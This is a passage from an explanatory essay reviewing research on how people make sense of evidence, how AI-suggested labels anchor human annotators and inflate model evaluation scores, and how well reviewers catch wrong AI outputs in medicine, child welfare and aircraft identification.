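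Groups of six are too small to establish that experts and novices use the same strategies. At that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, roughly the gap in height between men and women. The positive results are also weak. Sieck and colleagues were most struck that experts worked out what was happening before they proposed any action, while novices mixed the two. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference.

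The later experiments had 60 participants: 20 laypeople, 23 newly trained specialists without field experience and 17 specialists with field experience. Only four of the experienced specialists counted as experts, and several participants objected that their field was too new to have any. They all read a version of the Afghan governor's story without its ending and thought aloud about it. The percentages below are the share of each group that gave a particular response.

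| Response | Laypeople | Trained novices | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned evidence that the governor was hostile | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Wanted to suspend judgement | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Considered that he might support the US | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Considered that he might be acting pragmatically | 5% | 0% | 12% |

The groups differed most clearly on culture, which is subject knowledge rather than a general reasoning technique. Training without field experience did not widen the range of explanations. The trained novices were the least likely to consider that the governor might be friendly, and hardly anyone in any group came near the true explanation.

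The same people then read about Serb students in Kosovo who travelled to college by bus under American escort. When the army reduced the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to none, daily riders fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. In the real incident, the students' mothers would not let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students make such decisions themselves, and even their Serb-born cultural adviser had missed the problem.

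Two simple questions would have led towards the answer: why did the students stop riding, and is someone else deciding for them? Five of the 17 participants with field experience asked the first question, compared with three of the other 43. The numbers were the same for the second. These differences are statistically significant, but would not be if one fewer person with field experience had asked. Only three participants thought of the families, and field experience made no difference to that. Participants could not get answers to their questions, so the experiment could not show whether asking them would have helped.

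Phillips and Battaglia report training results that fit the idea that knowledge matters more than general strategy. Ten Marine lieutenants practised simulated ambushes with expert mentors. In a pilot, practice with one kind of trap did not help students anticipate another, even though the terrain, units and mission stayed the same. In the main test, the lieutenants did better on new terrain when they had practised with the same kind of trap. Ten people from one profession are a narrow basis for a general theory, but the result gives some reason to doubt that advice to "think critically" would help a caseworker who knows nothing about lodgers.

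### A formal version

Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, turned the theory into a procedure that software can support. They call data "evidence" and frames "hypotheses". At each step *t*:

1. An extraction function turns raw information *I* into evidence: *E<sub>t</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>*(*I*).
2. A retrieval function selects hypotheses that the evidence brings to mind: *H<sub>t</sub>* = *r<sub>t</sub>*(*E<sub>t</sub>*).
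3. A scoring function *s*(*E<sub>t</sub>*, *h*) gives each hypothesis *h* on the list a number between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence.
4. If the best score reaches a threshold δ, the person accepts that hypothesis. Otherwise she looks for more evidence, adds hypotheses to the list, or does both, and then scores them again.

Suppose δ is set at 0.80 and a doctor examines a magnified photo of a skin lesion. The numbers here are invented. She first notices a regular network of pigment, which suggests an ordinary mole or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis.

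| Evidence so far | Mole | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pigment network | 0.68 | 0.20 | not on the list |
| The above, plus irregular streaks at the edge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| The above, plus a blue-white veil | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Neither of the first two hypotheses reaches the 0.80 threshold, so she looks again and finds irregular streaks. Both hypotheses now explain the evidence less well, and she has to add a new one, melanoma. Its score of 0.66 is the highest on the list but still below the threshold. She then finds a blue-white veil, which raises the score to 0.88, and she accepts the melanoma hypothesis.

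With a threshold of 0.65, she would have accepted "mole" at the first step and never compared it with melanoma, which was not yet on the list. The procedure stops at the first hypothesis that is good enough, which may not be the best one.

The notation omits half of Klein's original theory, in which the frame also influences what a person notices. For example, a doctor who believes she is looking at a mole may overlook the streaks. Zheng and colleagues' extraction function depends only on the raw information and the time step. Including the frame's influence would require something like *E<sub>t</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>*(*I*, *H<sub>t−1</sub>*), where the evidence also depends on the hypotheses from the previous step.

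They also built a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer, based on the psychologist's theory and on "evaluative AI", Tim Miller's proposal that software should help people weigh several hypotheses instead of recommending one. Its model estimates seven visual features of a lesion and derives possible diagnoses from them. A doctor can correct a feature, mark a suspicious area or add her own diagnosis, and the software lists the evidence for and against each candidate. The paper includes no user study and leaves tests with dermatologists for later, so it shows that the procedure can run on a computer but gives no evidence that doctors make better diagnoses with it.

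### Other accounts of sensemaking

Klein's theory is mostly about one person's thinking. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, whose 1995 book made the word "sensemaking" prominent, paid more attention to people's surroundings. He argued that people make sense of events in ways that suit their identity and social setting. They do it in retrospect, partly by acting on the situation, and alongside other work that competes for their attention. They rely on a few cues and settle for an explanation plausible enough to let them carry on. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies these seven properties of sensemaking to people who use machine learning.

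Weick's social property includes the audience that a person expects to check her conclusions. This is relevant to Marek, the caseworker whose manager marks him down for overrides. His frame for the file may be correct, but he also has to make sense of what his manager wants, which the data-frame theory does little to explain. Kaur and colleagues derive several claims about software from Weick's properties. One is that people who receive a plausible explanation of a prediction are not inclined to look for a more accurate one. Another is that an explanation does harm if people receive it before they have had a chance to reflect. Kaur and colleagues illustrate each property with an invented story about a user and do not claim to have shown that the property caused the outcome.

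Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card studied intelligence analysts. *Schools of sense-making*, an online overview of the field, describes their model as two loops: a foraging loop, in which analysts find and filter information, and a sensemaking loop, in which they build an explanation from it. The model helps locate where a problem arises. When a caseworker receives a file, someone else has already done most of the foraging, and if the contract is missing, she can't recover it by interpreting the rest of the file carefully.

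### Objections to the theory

Attfield and colleagues find the data-frame theory useful, but they think its notion of a frame conflates generic knowledge, such as what a lodger is, with beliefs about a particular case, such as that the second adult at this address is a lodger. They also point out that people often need several frames at once, and that the theory largely leaves out values, although values affect which questions people want to answer.

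Some frames exist outside people's heads. In a military exercise that Attfield and colleagues describe, analysts used a printed table of radio types to identify enemy units from radio messages. They crossed out the rows that did not match a message until only a few possibilities remained. The table was a generic frame that other people had compiled long before. A category scheme also consists of generic frames that somebody else chose. The town's scheme has two kinds of household, and the label "joint household" applies one of them to a particular applicant.

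A more serious objection is that the theory is hard to falsify, because it has a category for each way someone might respond to contrary evidence. If she keeps her frame, she is preserving it. If she changes her mind, she is reframing, and if she hesitates, she is questioning or comparing. Sieck and colleagues concluded that the six activities covered all the sensemaking they had seen in three years, but categories this broad would cover almost anything. Sieck and colleagues accept that the activities need a more precise description, and when they recoded the Bosnia comments, they could separate only three of the six with the data they had.

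According to Commoncog, the 2007 chapter makes at least one risky claim, that experts in natural settings commit to a frame early and watch for surprises. A single expert who succeeds by keeping an open mind would therefore refute the theory. Yet in the governor experiment, 59% of the people with field experience wanted to suspend judgement, about twice the share of laypeople. A defender could reply that this was a written exercise and that few of these people were true experts. Commoncog advises anyone who finds a counterexample to check whether somebody else performs better. This is reasonable, but without an independent test of expertise, it can be used to dismiss any counterexample.

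Some narrower claims are easier to test. Researchers can count the anchors people use, or give people misleading information first and see whether it affects what they look for later.

### A label as a ready-made frame

Klein and his colleagues developed the theory for people who start with observations and have to find a frame. A reviewer often sees the label, such as "joint household", before she opens the file, so she has a frame before she has picked out any data. This application of the theory is an inference that none of the experiments above tested, though Zheng and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat a system's recommendation as a frame.

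If the inference is right, the label should affect what the caseworker notices. In a file that contains both monthly transfers and a lodger's contract, caseworkers who see "joint household" should find the transfers sooner and remember them better, while those who see "single household" should do the same with the contract. This would help whenever the label is correct, because a good frame directs attention to the right places, as it did for the general in the desert.

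When the label is wrong, caseworkers will probably explain away weak contrary evidence one piece at a time, as Joe did with the towns. Many couples have separate phone bills, for example, and two names on the doorbell also prove little. Caseworkers would override the label mainly when they met a fact they could not fit in at all, like the Ohio River. So they would correct glaring errors more often than subtle ones, even if the subtle ones left just as many clues in the file. They would also err towards the model's label more often than away from it.

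Experience with lodgers should protect a caseworker better than a general warning to be careful, because it gives her a rival frame. Being able to ask the applicant for documents would also help. Phillips and Battaglia found that experienced people often act to produce new data, which they call shaking the tree. One naval commander couldn't tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, so he locked his weapon sights on it to see what the pilot would do. The pilot turned away. A reviewer who has only a file and two buttons can't produce new data in this way.

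But a caseworker who distrusts the model may treat its label as one more piece of data from a doubtful source rather than as a frame, much as the Major treated the junior officer's report. The theory allows for both reactions, so researchers can test it here only if they specify in advance when they expect each one. One obvious condition to test is whether the caseworker sees the label before or after reading the file. If she reads the file first, she has already chosen her own anchors, so she should find it easier to question a label that contradicts her view than if she had seen the label from the start.

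## How a suggested label changes the human label

The data-frame theory implies that a label shown first affects what a person notices afterwards. Researchers who build text datasets have come close to testing this. They pay annotators to label texts, and many now let a language model suggest the labels.

Much annotation is interpretive, so an annotator can accept a plausible suggestion without making a demonstrable error, even if she would never have chosen that label herself. Researchers can detect the suggestion's influence only by comparing the labels people give with and without it.

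### An experiment with 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from group conversations in which New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and their vaccination decisions. Community workers had written 20 categories for labeling the excerpts, such as "Family & Friends" for relatives who influenced a health decision. An excerpt could get several labels or none. Annotators who saw no suggested labels had low to medium agreement, depending on the category.

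In one excerpt, a speaker praises an organisation for its children's activities and the jobs it offers. The suggested label was "Employers", which the scheme uses only for workplaces that play a part in health decisions. The speaker mentions no such decision, but the conversation was about health decisions, so an annotator could defend accepting or rejecting the label.

In the experiment, 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. Each annotator took part in only one condition. A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text under the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. For a fourth group, the software highlighted the suggested labels among the answer options. Other groups repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 or with conversations from Boston.

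Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators had also given.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

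The ranges cover all three ways of showing suggestions, so the note about AI cannot have made much difference. Highlighting produced the 38% in the last row. With Llama's suggestions, the majority gave 65% of the model's labels.

A majority vote can exaggerate a change in individual behaviour. Suppose each of five annotators independently gives a label with a probability of 45%. At least three of them will then give it 41% of the time. If the probability rises to 70%, a majority will give it 84% of the time. A 25-point change in each person's behaviour becomes a 43-point change in the result. Real annotators do not follow this model exactly, because some labels are more obvious than others, but it shows that overlap with the suggestions can double without anyone copying every suggestion.

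The suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels, though some of the extra time probably went to an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task and the community better.

The annotators' performance on test questions did not change significantly. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the results could show that annotators were still reading, but not whether they were accepting the suggested labels too easily on difficult excerpts.

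### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

To find out how good a classifier is, developers compare its labels with a set of reference labels that they treat as correct. Writing these from scratch is slow, so it is tempting to have people correct the model's labels instead. The score then rises in four steps:

1. The model labels the texts.
2. Reviewers see its labels and keep many that they would not have chosen themselves.
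3. The developers use the reviewed labels as the reference.
4. They score the model against this reference, and every label that a reviewer adopted counts as a success for the model.

The usual score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as:

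F1 = 2 × matches / (number of model labels + number of reference labels)

The label "Basing decisions on data", for example, was for people who considered research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. The majority of the control group gave it to 4 excerpts, while the majority of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text gave it to 19. Schroeder and colleagues report that GPT-4's F1 score on this label was 0.36 against the control group and 0.81 against the group that saw suggestions. If both scores cover the same excerpts, GPT-4 must have given the label to 18 of them, and the other counts in the table can be calculated from that number.

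| | Reference made without suggestions | Reference made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's labels | 18 | 18 |
| Matches | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

An appendix to the paper gives the number of GPT-4's labels as 12. That count is probably wrong, because it would cap the second F1 score at 0.77.

GPT-4's labels are the same in both columns. It applied the category far too often when measured against the first reference, but was nearly always right when measured against the second. Its average F1 across all 20 categories rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the reference.

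The increase varied widely between categories. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have understood this category differently from the annotators, who then moved towards its understanding. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", the score was 0.81 against either reference.

The lower scores could understate GPT-4's accuracy, because they measure agreement with the majority of five annotators, who may have been wrong where GPT-4 was right. But unlike the higher scores, they are independent of the model. Reference labels made with GPT-4's suggestions would probably also favour GPT-4 over a competing model whose labels the annotators had never seen.

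The suggestions can also affect what researchers conclude about the speakers. The scheme has three categories for people's own reasons for their health decisions. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three, well behind "Getting back to normal" with 16 excerpts and "Not wanting to get the virus" with 21. In the labels made for the same residents' statements with GPT-4's suggestions, it tied for second. A health department that read the first set of labels might see little reason to publish more vaccine statistics, while the second set would make publishing them look sensible.

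### Why agreement no longer shows reliability

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by whether different people agree on them. This works when people label independently, because the text and the instructions are then the main things they have in common. If two people choose "Employers", something in the excerpt probably led them both to choose it. But if both had first seen "Employers" as a suggestion, the suggestion could explain their agreement just as well.

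Suppose two caseworkers accept every label the town's benefits classifier gives to the same 100 applications. They would agree on all 100 even if 28 of the labels were wrong, so their agreement provides no information about the applications.

Agreement between models needs the same caution. Schroeder and colleagues compared Llama's labels with GPT-4's and found an average F1 of 0.62, higher than either model achieved against the control group. The two models may have detected things that people missed, or both may apply the categories in a way that most people do not.

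Higher agreement can still be an improvement if the suggestions are better than people's own labels. But someone has to establish separately that they are better, which is hard in an interpretive task. Some researchers also want to preserve disagreement, for example when they study how different groups understand hate speech. For them, a procedure that makes labels more alike removes part of the data.

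### Do experts resist suggestions?

Crowdworkers have little reason to defend their own interpretation of a stranger's conversation, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be more independent. Some earlier evidence suggests that model labels influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to documents with and without a model's suggestions. The experts' agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Measured against their labels, the model's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%.

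Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked much faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. But there were only four experts, so one or two who were especially fast or trusting could have a large effect on the averages.

A follow-up study, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), had six analysts assign 13 topics to school improvement plans. They agreed with the model 55% of the time when they worked alone and 73% when they saw its suggestions. Agreement was still 71% when the researchers warned them that the suggestions might bias them. Agreement between analysts rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

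But Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts assigned any of the 13 topics, and they conclude that the analysts did not rely on the model too much. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Analysts who worked alone assigned "Academic Assessments" to about 20% of passages, and the results are compatible with suggestions changing that share by anything from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 14. Suggestions could also change which passages analysts assign to a topic without changing how often they assign it.

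The order of the tasks is another problem. Every analyst worked alone first, then with suggestions, and finally with suggestions and a warning, so some of the increase in agreement may have come from practice. Practice may also explain some of the increase in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators labelled social media comments about housing, first on their own and then by correcting a model's labels. They agreed much more in the second round, and the distribution of their labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so a difference between the comments in the two rounds is unlikely to explain the change. Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity.

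Schroeder and colleagues avoided the practice problem by using separate groups. The evidence about experts shows an effect in the same direction as the evidence about crowdworkers, but the expert evidence is much weaker because no expert study here combines separate groups with a large sample.

### Blind labels first, or verification from the start?

Hiding a model's output until the person has answered keeps it from influencing the first human label. The language-learning company Duolingo did this for *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of short sentences in 11 languages. The labels record what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether they are a parent or a vegetarian.

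Gao and colleagues started with old labels of uneven quality. They used a model to help clarify the definitions and to find sentences where its labels differed from the old ones. For each language, one annotator then relabelled selected sentences without seeing the model's output. A senior expert reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and made random checks. If a case was still ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

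Blind annotation protects the first label better than the final one. Each label is yes or no, so whenever the expert changes an annotator's answer because the model disagreed with it, the new answer is the model's. If the annotator and the model make the same mistake, only a random check can catch it. The final labels can therefore drift towards the model's even when every annotator works blind, but the rule in favour of the annotator limits this.

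*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people agreed with a model's labels for Polish texts, which covered 24 emotions and other impressions, such as "ironic" or "trustworthy". Two annotators saw the model's labels for 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. Agreement between the annotators, and between each annotator and the model, was 70% to 80%.

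Langner and colleagues then had the annotators work without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so they returned to verification for another 160 texts.

The slight fall is weak evidence against a large anchoring effect (a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees) in this task. It comes from two people who had already practised with the model's labels, and the paper gives no figures for the blind condition. Suggestions were also easy to accept because the annotators had no definitions and had to identify every emotion that a text might evoke in a general reader.

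In the published results, each annotator agreed slightly more with the model (0.82 and 0.80) than with the other annotator (0.79), on a measure that uses the same formula as F1. Anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could a model that is good at predicting what most people would say.

Verification is a poor way to test the model, which was the purpose here, though it may be a reasonable way to save time if the aim is only to produce usable labels. A compromise would be to have people label a random sample blind and verify the rest, then score the model only on the blind sample.

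### Reminding or anchoring?

On a sympathetic reading, suggestions remind people of labels they overlooked. An annotator with 20 categories in mind can miss a passing reference to a vaccine study in a long excerpt. When she sees GPT-4's suggestion, "Basing decisions on data", she rereads the excerpt, finds the reference and agrees. If so, 19 may be a better count than 4, and people's labels become more alike because people leave fewer out.

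Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took extra time, which fits this reading, since people who copied suggestions without thinking should have been faster. *WhoSaidIt* gives it more direct support. Gao and colleagues compared the old labels with the revised ones and found that the old labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but a recall that was often only about 0.5. The original annotators were usually right when they gave a label, but they left out many that belonged. For instance, they had not applied "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence that means "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but the model did.

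That recall figure probably overstates how much people overlook. Gao and colleagues deliberately selected about twice as many sentences where the model and the old labels disagreed as where they agreed. They had also changed some definitions. "Adult", for example, now covered professional and financial responsibilities, so a missing "Adult" label on a sentence about a tax return might count as an omission even though the original annotator had followed her instructions.

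A better test would have to separate reminding from anchoring. Annotators could first label each excerpt blind, then be randomly given the model's real suggestion, a planted suggestion or a request to look again. The planted labels would sound plausible, but an expert panel would already have found no support for them in the excerpt. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, similarly included wrong suggestions in a task with checkable answers. The request to look again is necessary because people may find overlooked labels just by rereading.

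If suggestions mainly remind people, annotators should adopt the labels that the panel supports and reject the planted, unsupported ones. Suppose that when annotators are only asked to look again, 50% give a supported label and 5% give an unsupported one. If suggestions raise these figures to 85% and 7%, nearly all of the effect is reminding, but if the figures rise to 85% and 40%, much of it is anchoring. A separate group should see the suggestions from the start, since people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to influence.

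Looking at the labels that the model leaves out would also help. A reminder gives people a reason to add a label, but not to drop one they would otherwise have given. If annotators who see suggestions omit more of their own labels, they are relying on the model's list instead of looking for labels themselves. Schroeder and colleagues' overlap measure cannot detect this because it counts only the labels that GPT-4 suggested.

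The researchers could then ask people to label the same excerpts again a few months later, without suggestions. Someone who changed her label because of evidence in the text should usually give the new label again, while someone who just went along with the model is more likely to return to her original answer.

The panel itself must work blind. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which experts label contested cases in random order and explain each label, without seeing the models' predictions or the categories the researchers used to select the cases. Experts may still disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts was only 60% on the texts where language models disagreed most with one another, compared with 93% on other texts. When the panel is divided, nobody can say which suggestions are unsupported,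 so the experiment can only measure how far and in which direction the suggestions moved people's labels.

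## Whether reviewers catch wrong labels

When the right answer can be checked, researchers can plant wrong labels and count how often people override them. They have done this with heart sounds, mammograms and aircraft. In one American county, a software fault produced wrong scores in real decisions about children. People caught some of the errors in nearly every case, but the number varied enormously.

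### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 medical students and doctors classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year students, 19 were junior doctors still under supervision and 11 were experienced doctors.

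The physicians read beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in tests, but the researchers had edited its answers to get worse with each block of ten sounds. The edited answers were correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

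The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI label in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so the physicians were right exactly when they rejected the AI's label. This means they caught 58% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Half of the physicians gave a first answer before they saw the AI's, which shows how well they could do alone. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly between blocks, so harder sounds cannot explain the fall. Physicians with the AI never did as well as the better of the AI alone and physicians alone. In the first block they did worse than the AI's 90%, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided first answers.

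The data-frame theory suggests that a reviewer who studies the case first should find it easier to question a wrong label, and Schlicker and colleagues predicted the same. But in the last block, physicians who judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the whole experiment, but with 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in a single block would arise by chance about one time in eleven. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it counts against a large benefit in this task. Similar procedures have reduced overreliance in some other experiments.

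The physicians who judged first may have deferred to the AI because they came to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though the answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that her mistakes and the AI's are independent. By her estimate, the probability that the AI is right and she is wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. When they disagree, the odds are therefore six to one in the AI's favour, so it makes sense for her to defer. But if the AI is really right only half the time, the odds are four to one in her favour. Even a physician who hears every murmur can then give up correct answers because she overestimates the AI's accuracy.

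The experiment left out much of what a doctor would normally have, such as access to the patient and other test results. The AI also got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone. The mismatched displays make it hard to say what caused the results in the last block. Inexperience is not an obvious explanation, because the conclusions stayed the same when the researchers accounted for work experience.

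### Does experience protect reviewers?

An earlier experiment found a much steeper drop in accuracy when suggestions were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. The suggestions, supposedly from an AI, were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

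| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as their junior colleagues but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The columns compare different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a guess is less likely to be right than with heart sounds.

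An AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be inaccurate. A more accurate one can help radiologists overall, even if its mistakes sometimes mislead them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study with nine readers. Some of the AI's false alarms were harmless variations in the blood vessels of the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false alarms. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without the AI. They presumably knew these variations well and so had another explanation for what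 the AI had marked. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar pattern among radiologists in training. Wrong risk estimates from a language model made early-stage trainees less accurate, but the accuracy of advanced trainees held steady. Across all trainees, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84% to 67%.

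### Two cases in which people did better

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses official records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high risk that a child will have to leave home, it flags the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

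The county later discovered that a fault had set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those wrongly flagged.

Workers corrected scores that were too low much more reliably. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The results suggest that they were right, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated. These outcomes matter because the corrected score is only another prediction from the same model and doesn't prove that a child was at risk.

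The evidence that workers caught scores that were too high is weaker. They were less likely to investigate these cases only when the displayed score was in the top range. They investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, though something the caller reported may have justified some of these investigations.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how well 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, could tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants identified each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

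In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These rates include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when the advice was wrong.

These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier trials were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

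The reason for the difference is unclear. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions under pressure, but they also differ from the public in other ways. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022. Cadets changed their answers less often in general, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials in their analysis, this figure also counts people who kept an answer that was already right, so it is a poor measure of how often people refused a useful correction.

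### What makes an error easier to catch

The hotline workers had information that the faulty scores did not reflect. They had heard the caller, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct values for what the tool had read as zero. A physician with a recording, or a radiologist with a mammogram, has to check the AI's label against the same material the AI classified. If she isn't sure what she hears or sees, she has no second source to consult.

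Participants in the aircraft task had no second source either, but they did have a guide to the features of each side's planes. A wing tip that doesn't match the guide is a clear reason to reject a label. Judging a murmur depends more on a trained ear, so a physician can be right and still find it hard to defend her answer against a system that seems more accurate than she is.

Access to information may also explain why reviewers catch some kinds of error more easily in one job than in another. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme assess 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy women the AI had flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

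A false alarm marks a spot that the reader can check and may find harmless, but when the AI misses a cancer, she has no mark to check. Eye tracking fits this explanation, since readers fixated slightly less often on scans with missed cancers when they had the AI. However, the readers had seen every case before, which may instead explain their improvement on false alarms.

The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching risks that the tool had underestimated. The call or the records could alert them to danger even when the score was low. They may also have considered it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family unnecessarily. The type of error alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a reviewer will catch it.

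Reviewers with more time did not always catch more wrong labels in these studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that time to inspect the records helped the hotline workers. But participants in the aircraft experiment had only seven or ten seconds to identify each plane, while the physicians could replay a heart sound as often as they liked. Extra time probably helps most when a reviewer can use it to find new information.

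Practice without the model probably also affects whether reviewers catch wrong labels. The hotline workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The cadets and the public had five practice rounds with immediate feedback. This might teach people when to trust themselves, but practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues had accounted for other differences. Sánchez describes a trial in which even physicians with general training in AI still followed a model's wrong advice.

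People who resist wrong advice can also resist correct advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), a reanalysis of five earlier experiments, people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell only from 51% to 44%. But when their first judgment was wrong and the advice was right, they accepted the correction only about 10% of the time. Measures from signal detection theory can help distinguish the ability to spot errors from a general reluctance to follow advice.

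### Noticing that the system has got worse

A reviewer can catch a wrong label without realising that the system has become less reliable. The hotline workers seem to have done this when they corrected many individual scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not credit them with discovering the fault, and suggest that the workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs. Someone who drops one flagged case because the family's history looks harmless has little reason to suspect a problem in the database.

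People can also know roughly how often a system is wrong and still fail to recognize which of its labels to reject. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had students classify images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. The AI always gave the wrong label for one kind of image, which came up in 10 of 60 trials. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. Yet they misclassified 29% of the images that it always got wrong, compared with 5% of images that were just as mixed but that it labeled correctly.

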